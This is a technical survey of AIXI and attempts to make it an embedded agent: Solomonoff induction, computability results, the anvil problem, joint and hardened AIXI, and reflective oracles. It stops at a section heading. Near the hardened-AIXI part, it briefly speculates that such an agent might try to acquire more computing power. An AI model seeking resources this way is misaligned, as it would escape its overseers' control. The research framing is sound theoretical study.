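# Repairing AIXI or replacing it: reflective oracles, space-time embedded intelligence and logical induction

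## AIXI and the assumptions that fail

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It begins with no particular knowledge of its surroundings, learns from everything it perceives, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter meant it to define exactly what a perfect learner and planner would do with unlimited computing power.

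AIXI's exactness rests on the strong assumptions that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, has unlimited computing power, and never meets anything as complex as itself. None of these holds for a robot, a person or a program on a server. Each is an *embedded agent*, meaning that it is part of its environment and that the environment can run, limit, alter or destroy it. Hutter's model instead describes a *dualistic agent*, which interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving percepts.

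Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to remove these assumptions. Some keep most of AIXI and change one part, for instance by giving every program access to an oracle that answers questions about those same programs. Others start again with a different idea of what an agent or a belief is. Judging these attempts requires knowing what AIXI is, what researchers have proved about it, and where the proofs stop applying.

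### Predicting with every program at once

The learning half of AIXI is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Symbols arrive one at a time, and the predictor must give a probability for each possible next symbol. Solomonoff's idea was to feed coin flips, as if they were a program, to a universal computer (one that can simulate every other computer) and ask how likely its output is to begin with the symbols seen so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that collects much of the theory, writes the answer as

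$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\; x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $x$ is a finite string, $U$ is the universal machine, and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. The sum runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs contribute most of the sum, though every program that fits the data adds to it. The predicted probability that the symbol $a$ follows $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

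$M$ is not a probability measure, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing any more. A program that prints only 0110 adds to $M(0110)$ but not to $M(01100)$ or $M(01101)$, so the probabilities of the two continuations sum to less than the probability of the string they continue. A function that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*, which satisfies $\nu(x) \geq \sum_a \nu(xa)$ for every string $x$ and has a value of at most 1 on the empty string. An ordinary probability measure has equality in both places. The theory keeps $M$ as a semimeasure because no general procedure can tell which programs will stop printing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that a version of $M$ without these programs is harder to compute than $M$ itself, at least on some universal machines.

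The coin-flip description of $M$ is equivalent to describing it as a weighted average, or mixture, of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those whose values a program can approach from below. Each semimeasure $\nu$ gets a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. The average is at least as large as each of its weighted terms, and nearly all of Solomonoff induction's good properties follow from that.

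This property is called *dominance*. A distribution $Q$ dominates $P$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $Q(x) \geq c\,P(x)$ for every finite string $x$. For $M$, the constant is about $2^{-K(P)}$.

What this is worth becomes clear with a number. Score a predictor by *log loss*: at each step it loses $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to the symbol that actually came. A symbol with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Added up over a sequence, the losses come to $-\log_2$ of the probability of the whole sequence. Now suppose that the true source $P$ has a 100-bit description. Dominance gives

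$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 P(x) + 100$$

The predictor that knew the truth from the start does better than $M$ by at most about 100 bits, and that is the total over all time. Spread over a million symbols it is a ten-thousandth of a bit each. (The "about" is there because the length of a description depends, up to a constant, on the choice of $U$.)

For a deterministic source, the same argument bounds the number of mistakes. If the predictor always guesses the symbol it rates most probable, then whenever it is wrong, the actual symbol had probability at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore at least halves the mixture's probability for the true sequence. That probability cannot fall below $2^{-100}$, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes. For random sources, Leike and Hutter quote a bound of $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ expected mistakes, where $E$ is the expected number for a predictor that uses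 the source's true probabilities. However, Leike notes that on a computable sequence, the probability that $M$ assigns to the correct next symbol converges to 1 more slowly than any computable function.

Few mistakes is still a weaker thing than correct beliefs, and a planner needs correct beliefs. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins supplied the missing theorem in 1962. Suppose that every event to which $Q$ gives probability zero also has probability zero under $P$ (the technical name is that $P$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $Q$). Then, with $P$-probability 1,

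$$\sup_A \big|\,Q(A \mid x_{1:t}) - P(A \mid x_{1:t})\,\big| \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the data up to time $t$ and $A$ ranges over all events, including events about the whole infinite future. Leike illustrates it with ravens. If all ravens are in fact black, the predictor's probability for "no non-black raven will ever turn up" goes to 1, although it has only ever seen finitely many birds.

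Dominance implies absolute continuity, so the theorem covers $M$ and every computable source. Dominance is a stronger condition than the theorem requires. One of Leike's examples is a source that prints 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0, then behaves like a fair coin. The fair-coin distribution does not dominate this source, because the ratio of its probability to the source's shrinks as $(3/4)^t$ on an unbroken run of 1s. But with probability 1, a 0 eventually appears, after which the two make the same predictions, so beliefs still converge.

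All of these results hold only if the learning problem is *realizable*, meaning that the process generating the data is in the learner's hypothesis class. Every predictor needs some condition of this kind, because for any predictor one can build a sequence in which each bit is one that the predictor assigned a probability of at most 50%. The predictor will do badly on that sequence forever. The same construction, applied to AIXI, explains why AIXI's model of the world cannot include AIXI itself.

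### From predicting to acting

At each time step $t$, an agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions move motors and send data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The record of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. A *policy* maps histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

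Let the agent's last step be $m$. In the form given by Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and with the time index shifted by one, AIXI's rule for choosing its action at time $t$ is

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m} r_k\Big)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

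with

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

In the lower formula, $\nu$ runs over all lower semicomputable environments, and $\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The mixture $\xi$ is the counterpart of Solomonoff's $M$, with the same preference for short descriptions. In the upper formula, the bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. Each $\sum_e$ averages over what might happen next, and each $\max_a$ picks the best response to it. The two alternate because the agent will have seen $e_t$ by the time it must choose $a_{t+1}$. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. The past percepts and actions inside $\xi$ are the ones that occurred. The agent learns from them because an environment that gave the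 past percepts a low probability now has little weight in its predictions.

Versions with an infinite future multiply the reward at time $k$ by a discount factor $\gamma_k$, and the factors must have a finite sum.

In a simple example of this rule, only two environments fit the agent's history, one with a 3-bit description and the other with a 5-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The right button gives 0 in the more likely environment and 1 in the other. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. But the agent learns which environment it is in by pressing right once, so it can choose the better button at every later step. With $n$ steps left, always pressing left gives a total reward of $0.5n$, while trying right first gives $0.6n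 - 0.4$ on average. The two plans tie at four steps, and AIXI explores when there are five or more.

Much of what follows in this subject depends on the double bar in $\nu(e \,\|\, a)$, which marks everything to its right as an input. The environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, because the agent will choose the actions and needs to know what each choice would bring. Such an environment is called a *chronological semimeasure*. "Chronological" means that the percept at time $t$ may depend on actions up to $t$ but not on later ones. "Semimeasure" means that for each fixed next action, the probabilities of the next percepts may sum to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is not a probability distribution over histories. With two buttons, the percept probabilities after "left" can sum to 1 and those after "right" can also sum to 1, for a total of 2.

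Because AIXI treats actions as inputs, a dominance result holds for any policy, computable or not. If the true environment is in the class, the distribution over histories that the policy produces with $\xi$ dominates the one it produces with the true environment. Leike uses this and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to show that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. This convergence result does not cover *off-policy actions*, those the agent never takes, so AIXI may never correct a false belief that some untried action is terrible.

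*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal on average, meaning that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward across all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, and no agent could. The average-case claim is true almost by definition, so how interesting it is depends on the prior.

All of this still depends on realizability. Leike argues that the assumption is weak for a class this large, because current physics is computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. The argument seems right for weather or chess, but much less convincing when the environment contains other agents.

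### How far out of reach AIXI is

AIXI is well known to be incomputable, but the degree of its incomputability matters more, because only some incomputable functions can be approximated.

A function is *computable* if a program can produce its value to any desired accuracy. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce an endless list of lower bounds that rise towards the value. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce a list of guesses that converges to the value, though the guesses may go up and down and nobody ever knows how close the current one is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. These are the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Limit computable is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach, and anything higher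 takes an oracle that solves the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). Leike and Hutter therefore hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practice.

Solomonoff's $M$ is lower semicomputable, because $M(x)$ can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to a total each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The prediction $M(xa)/M(x)$ is only limit computable, because the approximations to the numerator and denominator both rise, so their ratio can move either way. $M$ is not computable. If it were, the sequence described earlier, in which every bit has a predicted probability of at most 1/2, would be computable too. $M$ would give its first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But a computable sequence has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, and its probability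 cannot fall below that weight.

AIXI has to compare actions as well as predict, and Leike and Hutter find two places where this makes things worse.

The first problem is ties. When two actions have exactly the same value, it does not matter which one the agent takes, but ever-better approximations never establish that the values are equal. In the toy case above, algebra shows that the buttons tie at four steps. With infinitely many environments in the sum, there is no such shortcut, and the action that appears better may keep changing forever.

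The other problem comes from the leak in semimeasures. The action rule above multiplies the entire reward sum by the probability that the interaction lasts until step $m$. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future lets $m$ go to infinity, so rewards in histories that end count for nothing. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The first action has the higher expected reward, but the original formula selects the second. Weighting each reward by the probability that the interaction lasts until that reward fixes this, and also lowers AIXI's level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

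| Agent, with an infinite discounted future | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for one known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with the original value formula | not limit computable on some universal machines | not limit computable on some universal machines |
| AIXI with the repaired formula | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |

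The usual summary is that exact AIXI is not limit computable but an approximately optimal AIXI is. This is fair, but the proof for exact AIXI concerns the original formula on a specially built universal machine. For the repaired formula, the known lower bound does not rule out limit computability, and Wyeth and Hutter write only that exact AIXI may be as hard as problems one level above it.

The approximately optimal version does not need to resolve ties. It refines its estimate of each action's value until every estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true value, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Stopping this procedure after a fixed number of steps gives an algorithm that can be run, and allowing more steps brings it closer to the ideal. A better-known computable relative, AIXItl, searches for proofs that a time-limited program performs well. Leike is unimpressed with AIXItl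 because it does not converge to AIXI as its limits grow. Neither algorithm is close to practical.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

The hypothesis class of AIXI contains the lower semicomputable environments. Could one of them contain a second AIXI?

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine, using a variant of the adversarial sequence argument. If AIXI's policy were computable, one could program an environment that computes what AIXI would do at each step, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does exactly that, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment would be computable, so it would have some fixed weight $w > 0$ in AIXI's mixture. In this environment, AIXI follows its own policy and earns nothing, so by the convergence theorem its estimate of its own future reward falls towards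 0. But the hypothesis that deviation earns 1 forever has predicted every percept perfectly, so AIXI must estimate the value of deviating as at least $w$. Eventually its estimate for following its policy drops below $w$, and AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the environment correctly computes AIXI's actions.

AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable, because if it were, it would also be computable. AIXI takes exactly one of finitely many actions after each history, so a program that listed all the correct pairs of history and action, in any order, would eventually list the pair for any given history and thereby determine the action. An environment in which a second AIXI responds to the first would have to reproduce this policy, so it falls outside the class of environments AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives this as the reason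 AIXI fails to model embedded agency, and Leike describes it as an asymmetry that places AIXI above its environment.

AIXI's incomputability does no harm when AIXI is alone in a computable world. Its actions are inputs that no hypothesis has to predict, and the convergence theorem holds for incomputable policies too. Problems arise when the world contains another agent of the same kind, or when AIXI has to treat its own actions as events in the world like any others. As Wyeth and Hutter note, a process outside the hypothesis class is then generating the history, and the guarantees no longer hold.

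Altogether AIXI has four failures that a theory of embedded agents would have to repair:

1. AIXI's own policy lies outside its hypothesis class, and so does the policy of any equal. AIXI therefore has no guarantee of learning to predict another AIXI, and the search for a large class that contains its own optimal agents is known as the *grain of truth problem*.

2. The model assumes a boundary between agent and environment that nothing can move or damage. Wyeth and Hutter mention the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. No hypothesis in the class describes a change to AIXI's own policy, such as an anvil dropped on its hardware would cause.

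3. Computation is free. AIXI's probabilities are what they would be if every program had already run to the end, so there is no room in the theory for *logical uncertainty*, the kind a chess player has who knows all the rules and the whole position and still cannot tell who is winning. Every real reasoner is in that situation most of the time.

4. Behaviour depends on the choice of prior, which comes down to the choice of universal machine. Solomonoff induction recovers from a bad choice because the data keep coming regardless. AIXI may never take the action that would correct its mistake, and Leike constructs priors under which it follows almost any policy one likes.

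The sections that follow test each proposal against these four.

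## Predicting one's own actions with the ordinary universal prior

The smallest repair to AIXI is to stop treating its actions as inputs. The agent instead applies ordinary Solomonoff induction to a single sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, so its hypotheses must predict its own actions too. The idea is old, and researchers mostly assumed that it fails. Wyeth looked for a formal proof of this and could not find one, so he and Hutter studied the question themselves. Their results only partly support the assumption.

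The repair responds to the second failure listed above, the boundary that nothing can move or damage.

### The anvil

Critics of AIXI usually make this complaint with a story in which a robot running AIXI drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops an argument by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. The defender proposes a scanner that reads AIXI's transistors and reports the readings to AIXI as percepts. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then predict the readings very well. But because it has no hypothesis about changes to its own policy, it would still be confident that damage to the transistors could not corrupt its memory.

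Some of AIXI's hypotheses do stop producing percepts, and the repaired value formula counts everything after that as zero reward. But Bensinger points out that a program that prints the record so far and then signals death forever is always more complex than some program that carries on as before. His objection seems right for the first anvil, because an agent that has never been destroyed has no data connecting anvils with the end of its percepts.

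The defender also suggests teaching by reward. In *The Problem with AIXI*, the trainers lower the reward a little as the robot starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger answers that small punishments at the edge of a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom. AIXI would also notice that punishments come when a human hand is near the button, and would test what happens when the hand is away.

These answers work against a trainer with a button, but they are weaker against pain sensors built into the robot, which Wyeth's reply relies on. Whoever builds the robot has to specify its rewards anyway, and can make damage to a joint lower them. AIXI can then learn to avoid whatever sets off the pain signal long before it has any model of what the signal means. Humans rely on pain in the same way. People who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies.

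Hutter has long held that the anvil problem will not matter in practice. According to a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue who had discussed it with him, Hutter expects the agent to learn about its body by watching itself act, as a person sees their own hand writing. The commenter makes an exception for the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions, which is where the difficulty lies.

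### When the hardware changes the decision

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) used the *Heating Up game* to try to isolate the difficulty. A box contains ten prizes. Action P takes one of them, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but working out how to do X requires an enormous computation to reverse a hash. The box has a thermometer, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0. Soares argues that AIXI's framework cannot express this game. Environments in that framework respond only to the agent's actions, but the reward in this game also depends on how much computation went into choosing the action.

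Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds the example unconvincing. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, then running them is one of its actions, and it will learn that some of them lead to heat and ruined hardware. If it has no such control, the test is unfair, though with experience it could still predict the heat. A reader had suggested in 2015, in a comment on So8res's post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, that a heat sensor would turn the problem into one about ordinary observations. Wyeth's objection seems sound for approximations, but ideal AIXI has no hardware to heat, so the objection does not refute Soares's narrower point about the framework.

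In Wyeth's improved version, the heat damages the agent's hardware and causes it to make decisions it did not intend. AIXI would never learn to expect this, because it plans its own decisions and does not predict them. A simpler example, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave.

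Suppose that cleaning the corridor earns 3. In the radioactive room, cleaning earns 4 and knocking over a drum of waste earns 0. Half the time, radiation makes the robot knock over a drum when it has decided to clean. A visit to the room therefore earns 2 on average, and the robot should stay in the corridor. After a hundred visits, AIXI's history contains about fifty cleanings that earned 4 and fifty knocked-over drums that earned 0. AIXI now accurately predicts the reward for each action. Its planning formula takes a maximum over each future action, so it plans to clean, expects 4, and goes back in. AIXI learns from the accidents what knocking over a drum earns, but not that it may knock one over again when it decides to clean.

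### Joint AIXI

Let $M$ be Solomonoff's mixture, now applied to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and let $h_{<i}$ be the history before step $i$. Wyeth and Hutter extract an environment from it by keeping only the predictions of percepts:

$$\xi^{\text{joint}}(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} M(e_i \mid h_{<i}\, a_i)$$

*Joint AIXI* is the agent that plans with $\xi^{\text{joint}}$ where AIXI plans with $\xi$.

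In AIXI's mixture, only percepts change a hypothesis's weight, but in the joint mixture each hypothesis also assigns probabilities to actions, so actions change its weight too. For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent presses the left button 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. Before any percept has arrived, joint AIXI gives them weights of 90% and 10% when it evaluates "left", and the reverse when it evaluates "right". It treats the choice of action as evidence about the world, which is characteristic of evidential decision theory (discussed in a later section). This effect depends on hypotheses that connect the agent with its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter show that if every hypothesis is an independent pair of a policy and an environment, with independent prior weights, the evidence from actions cancels and the joint mixture reduces to AIXI's,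 up to a constant factor.

Joint AIXI would still walk into the radioactive room. It is better equipped to predict its own mistakes, but its planning rule takes the same maximum over every future action as AIXI's. Wyeth therefore prefers to combine joint prediction with planning only one step ahead.

### A copying environment that defeats the predictor

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint predictor in a very simple environment. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action just taken. Every second symbol in a history therefore copies the one before, as in 00 11 11 00 11. AIXI's mixture learns this pattern quickly whatever the actions are.

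The joint predictor may fail to learn a simple rule for some bits of a sequence when the other bits are incomputable. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that for some sequences in which every even bit copies the preceding odd bit, the probability that $M$ gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1. The motivation was classification, where one would like Solomonoff induction to learn labels that follow a simple rule even when the images being labelled follow no computable pattern.

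The proof uses the leak in semimeasures. For a given $n$, an algorithm starts with an empty string $z$ and computes increasing lower bounds on $M$. Whenever these bounds show that one of the two continuations of $z$ has a probability above $2^{-n}$, the algorithm appends the *other* symbol to $z$. Each addition lowers $M(z)$ by more than $2^{-n}$, and $M(z)$ is at most 1 at the start, so the additions stop after fewer than $2^n$ steps. At that point $z0$ and $z1$ each have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.

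The string $z$ itself is much more probable than that. The recipe depends only on $n$, which a program can encode in about $2\log_2 n$ bits. Such a program prints $z$ as the recipe unfolds, then watches the bounds forever without printing again. So $M(z)$ is at least about $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor. For $n = 20$ and ignoring the constant, that is 1/400 for $z$, against about two millionths for its two continuations together. After $z$, the predictor gives more than 99.9% of its probability to the sequence ending there. (A Solomonoff predictor can therefore be nearly certain that its data are about to end, though only after rather special data.)

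An adversary who supplies one more symbol anyway can start again with a larger $n$. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into one infinite sequence, making each string extreme enough that the effect persists despite the symbols before it. They then double every symbol. Any program that prints a string and then stops printing has a counterpart, longer by a fixed number of bits, that prints each symbol twice but stops printing just before the last copy. A fixed share of the leak therefore remains where these last copies are due, and the correct copy infinitely often gets a probability below some constant less than 1.

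A joint mixture does not contain the obvious hypothesis, "rewards copy actions", because every hypothesis in it must also assign probabilities to the actions. The nearest candidate is "rewards copy actions, and actions are coin flips". Its probability halves at every action, while the program that prints $z$ and stops predicts every action correctly. The string $z$ has at least about $n$ symbols, so for $n = 1000$ the coin-flip hypothesis has a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$, against one in a million for the program that prints $z$. AIXI does not have this problem, because its hypotheses lose no probability for failing to predict actions.

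Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture, so the guarantees that depend on dominance no longer hold. On the bad action sequence, the joint predictor gives infinitely many of the correct rewards a probability below some constant less than 1, so the product of these probabilities over all the rewards goes to zero. AIXI's mixture contains the copying environment with a fixed weight, and its probability for the same rewards never falls below that weight. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint predictor either, since learning from actions should sometimes help.

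They also describe a variant that avoids the loss by turning each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing the environments. This mixture does dominate AIXI's. But only percepts update its weights, so the agent can no longer learn from its own actions which hypothesis is true, and that was the reason for including actions in the hypotheses.

### What normalization repairs

The failure so far comes entirely from the leak. In the bad sequence, the missing probability goes to "nothing more will come", and the correct copy always keeps a probability above some positive constant. This suggests dividing the leak out:

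$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

If $M$ gives 0.30 to the correct bit, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.69 to the sequence ending, the normalized probability of the correct bit is about 0.97. Most results about Solomonoff induction do not depend on normalization, and researchers usually leave it out for convenience, but the following result requires it. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a computable rule predicts some of the bits in a sequence and is never wrong, $M_{\text{norm}}$'s probability for those bits converges to 1, no matter how an adversary chooses the rest.

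They argue that when a program's output breaks the rule, a second program can detect the break and halt there. The probability of the wrong bit is therefore, up to a constant, no larger than the probability of a program that prints exactly the finite string up to the break and halts. Along any infinite sequence, the probability of such halting programs becomes negligible compared with that of all programs that fit the data.

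Wyeth and Hutter restate this in terms of agents. If the environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, and keeps producing percepts, the probability that the normalized joint predictor assigns to the next percept converges to 1 on every action sequence.

The last step of the 2011 proof rested on an unpublished theorem learned through private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that theorem and proved convergence another way. They set up a game in which one player gradually reveals $M$ and the other builds a rival semimeasure that respects the rule. A winning strategy for the second player limits $M$'s errors. Their theorem covers rules that a program can check on every string, including copying. It also gives a rate of convergence, since the sum of the squared errors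 is finite, though the bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also found that the plain sum of the errors on copied bits can be infinite even after normalization. With AIXI's own mixture, the sum for a rule with a $k$-bit program is at most about $0.69k$, plus a constant. When the sum is infinite, the product of the probabilities of the correct bits again goes to zero, so the normalized joint predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture either. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that the 2011 counterexample works for only some of the semimeasures that could serve as $M$, but their own result holds for all of them, which settles whether the earlier failure depends on that choice.

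In their sunrise example, a predictor on a bad sequence becomes ever more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet gives probability zero to its rising every day from now on. An agent that discounts the future steeply could tolerate this error, because it needs good predictions only a few steps ahead. An agent with a very long horizon would plan for the sun to stop rising, which never happens.

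Nobody has extended the positive result to environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think the ordinary normalized predictor probably fails there, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a predictor that uses a reflective oracle.

### Would joint AIXI ever choose the bad sequence?

All the negative results depend on an adversary who picks the actions after seeing $M$'s predictions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about those actions, and they say that joint AIXI may never produce the kind of sequence an adversary would.

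There is some reason to doubt that it would. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the sequences that give rise to this fear of eventual catastrophe are all incomputable, and that any computable random process produces one with probability zero, so an agent that flipped coins would avoid them with probability one. In the copying environment, pressing 1 every time also earns the maximum reward and produces a string of 1s, which $M$ learns almost at once. A bad sequence has to contain infinitely many 0s, and the agent forgoes a reward with each one.

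Neither point is a proof. Joint AIXI's actions need not be computable, and an agent that has not yet learned the environment may have its own reasons to press 0. So we don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong, not as a proposed solution. Wyeth and Hutter take a similar view. They think the trouble they had in proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture with actions as inputs.

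### Hardened AIXI

The other patch keeps that separate mixture and changes what the agent remembers. Wyeth and Hutter devised it for cases like the robot's, and Wyeth now calls it *hardened AIXI*, after radiation-hardened electronics. It starts from a corruption function $f$, which gives the probability that action $a'$ comes out when the agent chose $a$. This probability may depend on the history.

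Ordinary AIXI remembers the action that came out. Hardened AIXI ignores that record. It keeps the percepts and works out, from the first step onwards, what it would have chosen:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with some fixed way of breaking ties. The agent then chooses its next action as if it had taken the actions $a^*_1, a^*_2, \ldots$.

In the radioactive room, this changes what the agent learns. After ten visits, the reconstructed history contains ten decisions to clean, about five of which earned 4 and the rest 0. The natural explanation is that cleaning works half the time in this room, so hardened AIXI expects to earn 2 from another visit and stays in the corridor. The method also works if something always swaps left and right on the way to the motors, because the agent learns to choose right when it wants to go left.

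Wyeth proved that this works in general. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_f$ be a modified environment that receives the agent's choice, corrupts it according to $f$, and responds to the result. Hardened AIXI with corrupted actions in $\mu$ gets each sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI with uncorrupted actions in $\mu_f$. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is too, so it lies in AIXI's hypothesis class, the usual convergence results apply, and AIXI can learn the tampering as part of its environment.

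This answers the anvil problem better than pain alone does. Before releasing the robot, engineers interfere with its hardware in small, reversible ways while it watches. The robot learns that physical changes to a certain box make its choices come out wrong, and the simplest physics that fits the data implies that crushing the box would do so permanently. It can learn this without representing the box as what makes its choices. The engineers' interference is needed because seeing that computers exist might not be enough to teach it the connection.

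An approximation that recomputes every past choice takes roughly $t$ times as long at step $t$, but remains limit computable. Discarding the record of actual actions loses information unless the percepts include a view of the robot's own arm. The theorem also assumes that $f$ alters only the outgoing action, so it doesn't cover radiation that damages the stored percepts or the recomputation itself.

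Real approximations raise a further problem, because their choices improve with more computing time. A robot that recomputes an old decision on a faster processor may get a different answer from the one it acted on, and the difference would look like corruption. It might conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption, and try to acquire more. Wyeth raises this possibility but has not been able to prove that it happens.

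## Reflective oracles: programs that can ask about themselves

AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, and the problem starts with Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that learns. Solomonoff induction's predictions are only limit computable, so it has no hypothesis for a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor. The obvious remedy is to give every program an oracle strong enough to compute those predictions.

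### Why a more powerful oracle does not help

A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program will stop. With one, a program can compute Solomonoff's predictions to any accuracy. But if the hypotheses may also call the oracle, the class of hypotheses grows to include programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, which the oracle does not cover. Predicting with this larger class requires a stronger oracle that determines whether programs using the first oracle halt.

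Kusum states that, for any deterministic oracle, the best predictor over the programs that use the oracle is limit computable with the oracle's help, but never computable. The next oracle up can compute that predictor, but if the hypotheses can also use the new oracle, their best predictor is again not computable with it. This is because, if the predictor were computable with the oracle, some program in the class could print the adversarial sequence from the first section.

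Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider an oracle that doesn't reveal which programs halt. It returns the output bit of any program that has one, and may return either bit for a program that runs forever. This fails as well, because a program can call the oracle to get its own output and then print the opposite bit. Such a program always halts, so the oracle has to return the bit it prints, but the program prints the opposite of whatever the oracle returns. Filtering out the programs that run forever doesn't work either. *Multibit reflective oracles* points out that the halting problem rules out such a filter for programs that can call it. A program could query the filter about itself and then run forever if the answer was that it halts.

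### The definition

The way out, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced, is to ask about probabilities and to let the oracle answer at random in borderline cases. Programs may flip coins and may call the oracle $O$. Write $\lambda_T^O(b \mid x)$ for the probability that program $T$, given the history $x$ and access to $O$, halts and prints the bit $b$. A query $(T, x, p)$ consists of a program, a history and a rational threshold. It asks whether $T$ prints 1 after $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. If $O(T,x,p)$ stands for the probability that the oracle answers yes, then $O$ is *reflective* when every query satisfies

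$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0$$

For a program that always halts, the second line means that the oracle answers no when the program outputs 1 with probability below $p$. If that probability is exactly $p$, neither line applies, and the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

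In the 2015 definition, a query consisted of only a program and a threshold. The versions built for Solomonoff induction added a history. Another early version used queries about whole strings of output, but in the words of a forum post's title, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, because a program that prints one bit for each history can produce a sequence of any length if each bit is added to the history.

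The definition is circular because $\lambda_T^O$ depends on $O$. The program in the query may call $O$, perhaps with a query about that same program. The definition therefore gives a consistency condition that $O$ must meet but no method for finding such an $O$.

### The program that does the opposite

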